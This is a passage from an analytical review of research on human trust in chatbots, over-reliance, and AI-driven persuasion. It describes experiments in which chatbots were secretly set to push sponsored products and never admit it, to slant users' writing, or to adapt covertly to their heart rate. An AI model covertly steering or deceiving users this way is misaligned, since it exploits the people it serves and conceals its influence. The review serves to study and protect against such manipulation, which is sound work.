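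A defender of the presence account could compare presence to an optical illusion in which two lines look unequal even after someone has measured them. Reminders would then have no effect on presence. That is possible, but presence researchers would have to give up the idea that noticing the technology weakens presence, which is their reason for counting breaks in presence. They need to choose between these two accounts before running the experiment.

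### Harm without a lapse

Some users are clearly in distress, and *Speaking to No One* is about this vulnerable minority, not typical users. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is hundreds of thousands of people a week, but a possible sign isn't a diagnosis, and the figure doesn't show whether the distress began before they used the chatbot.

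On this account, a chatbot's fluent replies make it seem that someone remembers and understands, when nobody is there. A lonely or grieving person may find it hard to stop using the chatbot because stopping feels like ending a relationship, but continuing means setting aside what the chatbot is. Some people resolve this conflict by deciding that a real companion exists inside the system and that something is suppressing it. They may think about the AI all day. Their problem is a false belief about the AI, which a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" doesn't contradict.

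Sceptics think typical users are harmed because they lack information, not because they forget they are using AI. On this view, it would have helped the man to know about the publisher's payment, but not to be reminded that he was talking to software. An investigator who accepted this explanation would spend less time on his state of mind and more on the company's contracts.

The explanation works less well for feeds. Most of the Facebook users Eslami and colleagues interviewed in Illinois didn't know a filter existed, so they could hardly have kept it in mind. Even for chatbots, the experiments on politeness and closeness don't test the sceptics' main claim, because none of them gave people a decision that remembering the AI would have improved.

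## Does overlooking the AI lead people to trust it too much?

Someone who takes a chatbot's praise of a novel as they would a friend's may believe it more than they should. Many people worry about human-like AI for this reason. Researchers have often tested whether human-like features raise trust, but less often whether the extra trust is excessive. They have hardly tested whether it arises because people stop noticing that they are dealing with an AI.

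### Trust compared with what the machine can do

When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew trusted it too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat both as failures to trust the machine as much as it deserved.

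Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or buying the recommended book. An operator can trust a machine without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. Calibration is how well trust matches the machine's capabilities, not how much trust there is, so complete trust in an excellent system is better calibrated than slight trust in a useless one. Here, trust calibration refers to reliance rather than attitude, because researchers can count the answers a person accepts but have to ask about an attitude.

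Trust should also vary with the task. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* for whether that trust varies with particular functions and moments or applies only to the system as a whole. A well-calibrated user might trust a chatbot on the plot of *Moby Dick* but doubt it on a novel published last week.

People can be right about one aspect of a system and wrong about another. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). The man may be right that the chatbot knows a lot about novels, but he is wrong about its purpose because he doesn't know that it is also there to sell one of them. Testing its knowledge of novels wouldn't reveal his mistake.

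### Three people with the same assistant

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and three people each decide which to accept. Maya accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Tom accepts 78 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Leo accepts 80 answers at random without reading them, which on average means 64 right and 16 wrong. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and *under-reliance* is the share of right answers a person rejects.

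| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80 | 15 | 75% | 0% | 85 |
| Tom | 78 | 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 93 |
| Leo | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Tom is much better calibrated than Maya, but a trust questionnaire might not show this. Maya could rate her trust at 6 out of 7 because nearly all the answers sound right to her. Tom could also choose 6 because he has found that the assistant is usually right and that he can catch most of its mistakes. If he chose 7, he would look like the one who trusts too much.

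Counting accepted answers isn't enough either, because researchers need to know which answers were right and whether people accepted those more often than the wrong ones. Leo accepts 80% of the answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, which looks like perfect calibration. But he makes the most mistakes, because he is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

People's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to how they behave. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

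Research on chatbots often relies on questionnaires alone, and *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025), a review of 40 articles, found that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) is an extreme case. It argues that a chatbot can calibrate trust by asking questions and refusing to give advice, but its pilot study had four participants, only one of them in the comparison group. Its questionnaire was about user experience, which could be good in any row of the table above.

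Even when researchers measure reliance, they seldom record what led to it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people handle AI answers that may be false. Nearly all measure reliance, but only six examine whether people checked the answers, and only two examine whether people were sceptical, in the sense of recognising that an answer might need checking. Scepticism is close to momentary awareness but differs from it, because a person can doubt an answer without thinking about AI, or keep the AI in mind without doubting the answer. The paper also warns against using satisfaction as a substitute measure. In one experiment it describes, people found searching with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led to less accurate decisions.

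### Which features raise trust

A chatbot can seem more human without seeming more trustworthy. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high. For the other 57, they did the same with its cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what the user thinks and feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Each person had 18 exchanges on one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

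Raising the chatbot's warmth from the lowest to the highest setting increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points and trust by 0.60. The same change in competence increased trust by 2.31 points but had no detectable effect on human-likeness. Affective empathy added about half a point to human-likeness without detectably changing trust, and cognitive empathy raised both a little. People also found the chatbot more human when they discussed personal topics, but they did not trust it more.

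So human-likeness is a poor stand-in for trust. The study also doesn't show that anyone trusted the chatbot too much, because people had good reason to trust it less when the researchers had told it to be incompetent. Everyone knew from the instructions that they were chatting with an AI, so they had source knowledge. The researchers collected ratings of trust but did not measure momentary awareness, influence detection, reliance or accuracy.

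Eighteen exchanges might be too few for a user to start treating a chatbot as a person. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the study detected no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. But the Replika users who had most wanted social connection at the start later attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and users who attributed more of these qualities to it reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. In a statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and reporting such effects.

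The trial is weaker evidence on this point than its design suggests. Guingrich and Graziano randomised the daily activity, not how far people anthropomorphised Replika, so something else about these users could explain the link. Anthropomorphism also predicted reported effects about as strongly among people who played word games (0.31) as among those who used Replika (0.30), perhaps because some people give stronger answers on every scale. The trial's main outcomes didn't include trust, reliance or accuracy, so it can't show that anthropomorphism leads to too much trust. It also didn't measure how much users noticed the AI.

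In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, people who report more social presence with an AI assistant generally also report more trust in it. But in comparisons of artificial and human partners, people tend to find the artificial ones less socially present yet trust them about as much. The small study of "Sam" and "Chatbot D12" fits this pattern.

The link between anthropomorphism and trust also varies between cultures. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbot adoption, reports that anthropomorphism influences trust more in Eastern cultures and less in more individualistic ones. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-country experiment in which a more human-like chatbot increased anthropomorphism in every country sampled, but did not increase trust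 in all of them. Some design choices that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower them in another.

Pooling studies doesn't establish that a sense of social presence produces trust. Xu and colleagues (2023) ran one meta-analysis of how social cues affect people's sense of social presence with robots and another of how the cues affect trust. A cue could raise each for a different reason. For example, a quick, relevant reply can make a chatbot feel like someone and also show that it has processed the question correctly. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, collected 800 effect sizes from experiments that made text chatbots more human-like. Klein names rapport, trust and behaviour among the outcomes, but not whether the chatbot deserved the trust.

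### Agreeing with a friendly chatbot when it is wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people rely on it too much. They asked 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared next to each question. Three of the six answers each person saw were incorrect, so the researchers could see who agreed with the chatbot when its answer was wrong. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

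Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and nearly doubled them when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues take the first result as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance. Only that result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the two p-values are too close to justify treating the results differently. Warmth seems to have made people more inclined to agree in general, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

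Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on checking, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

As Maya's case would suggest, people with more general trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Participants who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot rejected right answers along with wrong ones. Those who knew more about AI gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not detectably more likely to check.

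Whether extra agreement does harm depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose people accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (both figures are invented). Doubling the odds of agreement raises these to about 89% and 57%. If half the answers are right, as in the experiment, correct decisions fall from 70 to about 66 out of 100. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, correct decisions rise from 76 to about 80. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers people accept, rises by the same amount in both cases. Warmth could therefore increase over-reliance while improving decisions overall, although accepting one wrong answer about medication might do more harm than rejecting several right ones.

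A chatbot's politeness may help people spot its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (2024), people took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers. Those with a polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting the false answers than those with a neutral one. This counts against the idea that any pleasant manner in a chatbot makes people credulous. It doesn't contradict Yazan and colleagues, because politeness isn't the same as emojis and enthusiasm.

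People with similar beliefs can also differ in how much they trust a chatbot. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day. Their test statistics imply that they analysed data from about 102 participants. Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when the expert chatbot did and 4.76 when the web page did. The first rating is about 0.6 standard deviations higher than each of the other two. Belief in the false claim fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

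Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility. But they asked about trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether self-correction prevented a fall in trust or only made it smaller. It is also unclear which group trusted Drew the right amount. A chatbot that catches its own mistakes deserves some credit, but here the researchers planned both the mistake and the correction. The study measured trust and the accuracy of beliefs, but not whether people went on to rely on Drew.

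In Sen and Lee's study, when Drew corrected itself, people who reported having disclosed more to it also changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). In that group, a closer connection went with more accurate beliefs, contrary to the usual worry about social connection. The same connection might have helped Drew persuade them of something false, but Sen and Lee did not compare Drew with a less sociable chatbot.

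### Does the machine have to disappear?

People might trust a human-like chatbot because they stop noticing that it is a machine and respond as they would to a person. They might also trust it because it seems more competent, or just because it is pleasant. Overlooking the AI leads to excessive trust only if the first explanation is at least partly right.

The existing experiments give little sign that overlooking the AI leads people to trust it too much. After each of six questions, Yazan and colleagues asked participants which answer the chatbot had chosen. Participants were therefore very unlikely to lose track of where the advice came from, yet the chatbot's warmth still seems to have affected them.

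People may also trust a chatbot more when they set its personality themselves. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people sliders for eight traits, such as vibrancy and subservience, and let them change one trait at each turn of the conversation. Adjusting these settings makes the AI difficult to overlook, yet participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust. This is the opposite of what one would expect if trust depended on people overlooking the AI, although the study was exploratory and having control over a system may itself make people trust it.

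In their meta-analysis of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and other automated agents, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) describe these agents as hybrids that can make people feel they are dealing with both a human-like entity and a machine. Social presence scores therefore have the same limit as the older presence questionnaires, and researchers would have to measure awareness of the machine separately.

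The other explanations have some support. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, where all participants knew they were talking to an AI, the warmest chatbots scored 0.40 points higher for competence and 0.74 points lower for frustration than the coldest ones. Part of warmth's modest effect on trust could therefore come from the chatbots seeming more capable or being less annoying to use.

Comments from Sen and Lee's participants suggest that lapses happen. One participant lost momentary awareness, writing, "I forgot that Drew was AI". Another decided, after learning of the false claim, that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant", but detected this influence too late to prevent the mistake. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, only 7 of 199 people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those counted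 it against the chatbot. The warmth may have influenced the others without their noticing, or it may not have influenced them. Nobody has measured such lapses systematically and tested whether they come before misplaced trust.

On this evidence, human-like features sometimes raise trust and may raise agreement with wrong answers, but it is still a conjecture that they do so by making people overlook the AI. A first step toward testing this is to vary the features separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with eight versions of a chatbot, which combine a computer image or a human photo, the name "bot#156" or "David", and a machine-like or human-like style of conversation. If overlooking the AI matters, the photo and the name should increase acceptance of wrong answers even when the conversation is machine-like. If pleasantness matters, the style of conversation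 should have more effect than the photo and the name, and so should pleasant features that are not human-like, such as an attractive page around a plain chatbot.

A researcher could test the competence explanation by first letting people answer twenty practice questions and see how often the chatbot was right. Once people know its record, they have less reason to judge its ability by its friendly tone, so the effect of warmth should shrink. If it doesn't, people probably weren't using warmth as a sign of competence.

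Testing whether overlooking the AI leads people to trust it too much requires an experiment that changes how aware of it they are in the moment. A researcher could give half the users a warm chatbot and half a neutral one, then remind half of each group of the AI's role just before they decide whether to accept an answer. If warmth works by making users overlook the AI, the gap between the warm and neutral chatbots should be smaller among those who were reminded. Comparing two gaps as precisely as Yazan and colleagues measured one would require about four times their sample, or 800 people, and their own result was borderline.

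None of these experiments involved a feed, where over-reliance is harder to define because a feed doesn't give right or wrong answers. But the woman on the bus can still draw false conclusions from hers. A researcher could randomly give some users more clips about knee pain, then ask all users how common knee surgery is at their age and compare their estimates with the true figure. People who treat the clips as a fair sample should guess too high. If reminding people of the ranking before they answered reduced that error, that would be direct evidence that overlooking the software leads people to trust what it shows them too much.

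## Are people easier to manipulate when they do not notice the AI's influence?

The man who bought the sponsored novel lacked influence detection, because he couldn't tell that the chatbot had steered his choice. That may have made him easy to steer. If so, a company that hides its sales pitch well enough could sell almost anything, and helping people notice the pitch would protect them.

Here, "manipulate" means steering people towards a result that benefits someone else, whether or not they notice. If the definition required the influence to be hidden, nobody could notice manipulation and still fall for it, so there would be no way to test whether noticing makes a difference.

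### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, put 2,012 American ebook readers in almost the same position as the man. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and expected to receive it afterwards. The software secretly chose a random fifth of the books they saw to count as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore on average no better suited to anyone than the rest, and a person under no influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

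One group used an ordinary search page with ten results, the top two sponsored. The other groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time and showed five books at once, one sponsored.

- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first, with its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Chat persuasion:** the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored book hard and never admit it.
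- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but a warning told participants that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had to persuade subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Correct picks among those who reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book, before and after debriefing |
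|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

What the chatbot wrote had a large effect, which was about the same for all five models. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the two placement conditions did not differ significantly.

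The search page is the closest of these conditions to a feed, because it influences people only through the order of items. Putting sponsored books at the top raised their share to 22.4%, which is not significantly above chance. That is mildly reassuring about rankings, but people choosing a novel have their own tastes and can scroll past the top two results. Order could matter more to someone searching for facts about an unfamiliar political candidate, who has less to go by. Unlike this search page, a feed also leaves things out.

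After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and why, and offered the swap again. In the chat persuasion condition, 26 people then gave up their book and 5 took theirs back. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. It fell by 1.2 points in the search condition, which was not statistically significant.

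Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most of those who kept them did not change their minds after the debriefing. But choosing a book over a dollar is weak evidence of conviction. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so many of them can't have wanted it much. The figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason for regret. And 26 people gave up their book after the debriefing, about one in six of those who had first kept it, which is not negligible.

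### Scoring what people noticed

Before the debriefing, participants answered yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score was the share of those picks that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. In the chat persuasion condition, 22.3% reported bias and 80.1% of their picks were right, so the average score was

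0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

(In some other rows the product is slightly off, because the published figures give each of the five models equal weight.)

The low score therefore comes mostly from people who reported nothing. Those who suspected the persuasive chatbot usually knew which book it was promoting. In the placement conditions, about 11% reported bias, but they picked correctly not much more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Some of them probably meant something else by "bias", such as a preference for bestsellers. Every group had sponsored books, so it is unknown how many people would report bias in a system without them.

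The labelled condition shows a bigger problem with the question. Everyone in it had read that the chatbot would promote some books, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was telling them. Or many people may not call an openly announced promotion "bias". If so, they saw the promotion, and the score understates what they noticed.

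The question is also about the system rather than the person answering, so a participant who correctly names the sponsored book may still be sure that she chose it on its merits. To measure influence detection fully, a researcher would have to ask both which books the assistant favoured and whether the participant would have chosen the same book without it. Researchers can't check the second answer for one person, but they can for a group. If sponsored choices rise by 34 percentage points and only 5% of people think the assistant changed their choice, most of the people it steered did not realize that it had.

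### More noticing, more persuasion

Under concealment, people noticed less and also made fewer sponsored choices, the opposite of what one might expect if noticing protected them. The detection score fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, and sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Labels nearly doubled the detection score, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance.

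The likely reason for the first result is that a chatbot trying to avoid suspicion pushes less hard. In the chat persuasion condition, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books. Under concealment, the difference was 29 words, and the chatbot appealed less to the reader's own tastes. Differences like these statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap in sponsored choices between the two conditions. Because hiding the pitch also weakened it, the result doesn't show what would happen if people failed to notice a pitch of the same strength.

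Two invented explanations show how little the comparison reveals. Both reproduce the actual results almost exactly.

| Share choosing a sponsored book | Chat persuasion (22% notice) | Concealed persuasion (15% notice) |
|---|---|---|
| *If noticing protects people:* those who notice | 44% | 28% |
| those who don't notice | 66% | 43% |
| everyone | 61% | 41% |
| *If noticing makes no difference:* everyone | 61% | 41% |

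Comparing participants in the same condition who did and didn't report bias would not settle the question either. The chatbot adapts to each conversation, so it promoted books more aggressively to some people than to others, which could make those people both more likely to notice and more likely to give in. Participants were also asked about bias after they had chosen, and someone who has just turned down a heavily promoted book has a good reason to remember the promotion.

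Comparing the labelled and unlabelled conditions is more informative, because the chatbot's wording was nearly the same in both. The labels raised the share of people who reported bias by 17.6 points and lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points. If labels affect choices only by making people notice bias, sponsored choices fell by 5.7/17.6, or about 32 points, among the people whom the labels caused to notice, which would be strong protection. But the margin of error on the 5.7 runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the effect of noticing could be anything from a fall of about 72 points to a rise of about 6. The assumption is also doubtful, because people who reported no bias had seen the labels too and may have been influenced by them. And the labelled condition ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people. We therefore can't tell from this study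 whether noticing bias protects people strongly or not at all.

The chatbot steered some participants who reported no bias. Chat persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with chat placement, so it must have changed the choices of at least about 34% of participants. Only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if the chatbot steered all of them, it also changed the choices of at least another 12% of participants, who reported none.

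To isolate the effect of noticing, a researcher would have to keep the sales pitch constant. Everyone could read the same prewritten descriptions of five books. Just before choosing, a random half would read in a note that the assistant had written three times as much about one book as about the others, and the other half would read an equally long note about delivery. Any difference in how often the two groups chose a sponsored book would then come from the note.

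### An assistant that finishes your sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied influence from a tool that looks like a typing aid rather than a source of advice. They had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. For the others, a writing assistant running on GPT-3 offered to continue the text whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time, ask for new ones or ignore it. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

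People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions.

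Laziness explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But participants accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole, and the effect persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were slanted. When the assistant agreed with them, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when it disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Of the participants it agreed with, 34% said yes, compared with about 20% of those it disagreed with. So the group that noticed the slant more often was less likely to report being affected by it. They may have been right, because they also accepted fewer suggestions. Still, a researcher who asked only one of these questions would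 get the wrong idea about who detects influence. It is also a little uncertain which participants the assistant agreed with, because they reported their original opinions only after it had had a chance to change them.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people in all. The topics were weightier and included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias.

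This time the researchers also warned people about the bias, both before and after the writing task, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that awareness protects people, but being warned about bias is different from noticing it. A writer who knows that the assistant is biased still has to recognise the bias in a particular half-sentence when she accepts it. Afterwards she would have to work out what she would have thought without the suggestion, which she has no way to do.

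### People who noticed and moved anyway

Political bias is easier to spot. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share of the budget by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised education's by 5.0. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

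Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot said it was biased. It influenced them about as much as it influenced the others who used one, with no significant difference in either task. This is the best evidence that people can recognize a chatbot's bias and still be swayed by it.

The finding of no difference between people who noticed the influence and people who did not is weaker than it sounds. Fisher and colleagues point out that they may have had too few participants to find a difference, and that they could not randomly assign people to notice. The 54% counted as detectors may also include people who guessed. The researchers counted "likely yes" and "definitely yes" as detection and "likely no" and "definitely no" as a miss, so a person who guessed would count as a detector half the time. If many of the detectors were guessing, the two groups would look alike even if actually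 noticing helped a good deal.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI than the general public moved less in one of the comparisons, and there were weak signs of the same pattern in two others. However, people's confidence about technology is a poor guide to how much they know about it.

Knowing that an AI is present does not stop people from following it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of a biased algorithm, which the researchers introduced as an AI trained for the task, and could change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. The AI's answer was labelled on the screen, so nobody could have overlooked its involvement. It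 gave no reasons, so people presumably changed their answers because they thought it might be better at the task than they were.

### A chatbot with access to your pulse

A chatbot can also adapt to information that people don't know they are giving it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each had four spoken conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. The headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations, in one of which the chatbot had received the measurements.

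In the half of the study where the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. After participants knew about the sensing, that advantage shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, excluding three in which the person had started out neutral.

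Disclosure may not have caused the fall in the chatbot's persuasiveness ratings, because it always came at the midpoint, after people had already argued with the chatbot twice. The ratings fell abruptly at that point instead of drifting down, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of order. There was no sign that opinions moved any less after disclosure, so people may have thought the chatbot less persuasive without becoming harder to persuade.

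It is also unclear what the measurements contributed. The chatbot with sensing had extra instructions as well as extra data, and about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. It may have been more persuasive because it made statements instead of asking questions, rather than because it had data on people's pulse.

Wei and colleagues gave participants a social presence scale but left it out of the analysis. The data could have shown whether people conceded more in conversations where the chatbot felt more like a person. With 24 participants, the result would have been only suggestive, but still useful because few studies have collected both measures.

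One participant knew about the sensing but said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." This person had source knowledge, and probably momentary awareness too, but could not connect the sensor to any particular sentence. Participants had been told about the sensing, but to detect its influence they would have had to compare the chatbot's replies with what it would otherwise have said, which users never see.

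### Why fluent answers may escape scrutiny

People are not generally gullible. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has documented that most propaganda and advertising campaigns have achieved little. Dan Sperber and colleagues explained this in 2010 with *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental processes that check what other people tell us as we take it in. These processes look for reasons to doubt, such as a speaker who hesitates, has something to gain, has been wrong before, or contradicts what we already know. If they find none, we provisionally accept what we hear.

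*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that chatbots may pass these checks without deserving to. A person who speaks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, so fluency is a reasonable sign of knowledge. A language model is equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong. Patience and helpfulness also take effort for a human adviser but not for a chatbot. Maynard calls such features *honest non-signals*. They are honest because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and non-signals because these qualities do not indicate what they would in a person.

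People have learned to discount the praise in advertisements because, Maynard argues, everyone knows it takes little effort to produce and comes from someone who wants their money. A chatbot's answer, however, looks as though it took effort, responds to the user's own question, and comes from something with no visible stake in the outcome. People become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, but a conversation with an assistant looks like help. Some users also ask the chatbot whether an argument is any good, leaving the checking to it.

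Unlike the presence view, this account doesn't require the user to overlook the AI. The man could think "this is a program" at every turn and still find no reason to doubt what it wrote about the novel. Maynard cites experiments in which easily processed statements seemed truer even to people who knew better, and another in which warnings did not remove the effect. If the same happens with chatbots, reminding users that they are talking to an AI would do little.

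Telling users who paid should do more, since vigilant people look for hidden motives. Maynard expects people to be more vigilant when someone warns them that an AI may be misleading. The experiments only partly support this, and greater vigilance may not change the outcome. Salvi's labels made more people report bias but did not clearly reduce sponsored choices, and the warnings about the writing assistant did not reduce the shift in opinion.

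Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and limits it to AI that its makers designed to be useful. The paid-for novel falls outside that limit, but the same reasoning applies to it. The chatbot itself gains nothing from the sale, but the publisher and the company running the chatbot do, and the user sees neither of them in the conversation.

### Good arguments and missing ones

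A simpler explanation is that people who notice the influence still go along because the argument was good. A person who hears a strong case for a higher education budget can know that it comes from a liberal chatbot and still find it convincing. One of Wei's participants kept a firm opinion but thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid". On this view, low detection doesn't matter much and calling the influence manipulation insults people, because they would have made the same choice with full knowledge.

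The posts in Jakesch and colleagues' study leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If arguments had persuaded the writers, their posts should have drifted that way gradually as they read more suggestions. The researchers think the writers may partly have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, but could not identify the mechanism.

In Salvi's experiment, the software chose the sponsored books at random, so an adviser serving only the reader's interests would have led people to them about 20% of the time. The chatbot did so 61% of the time. It may have given a good reason for each sponsored book, but it could have found equally good reasons for the others and was instructed not to.

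The wording of the recommendations fits this. The chatbot almost always praised the sponsored books in superlatives, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other four books and flat descriptions that gave readers no reason to be interested in them. These are correlations, since the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, but they suggest why noticing might not help much. A reader who sees that one book is sponsored can discount the praise for it, but she can't supply the enthusiasm that the chatbot withheld from the others.

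Both explanations predict that people who notice the influence will often go along with it anyway, but they differ on what would change people's minds. After the debriefing, Salvi and colleagues offered people only a dollar. A better test would let them choose again from the same five books, with half seeing the chatbot's original descriptions and half seeing equally enthusiastic descriptions of all five. If the chatbot made a good case for the sponsored book, most people in both groups should stick with it. If it worked by underselling the alternatives, many more people should switch in the second group.

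## Do disclosure rules restore awareness, and does that protect people?

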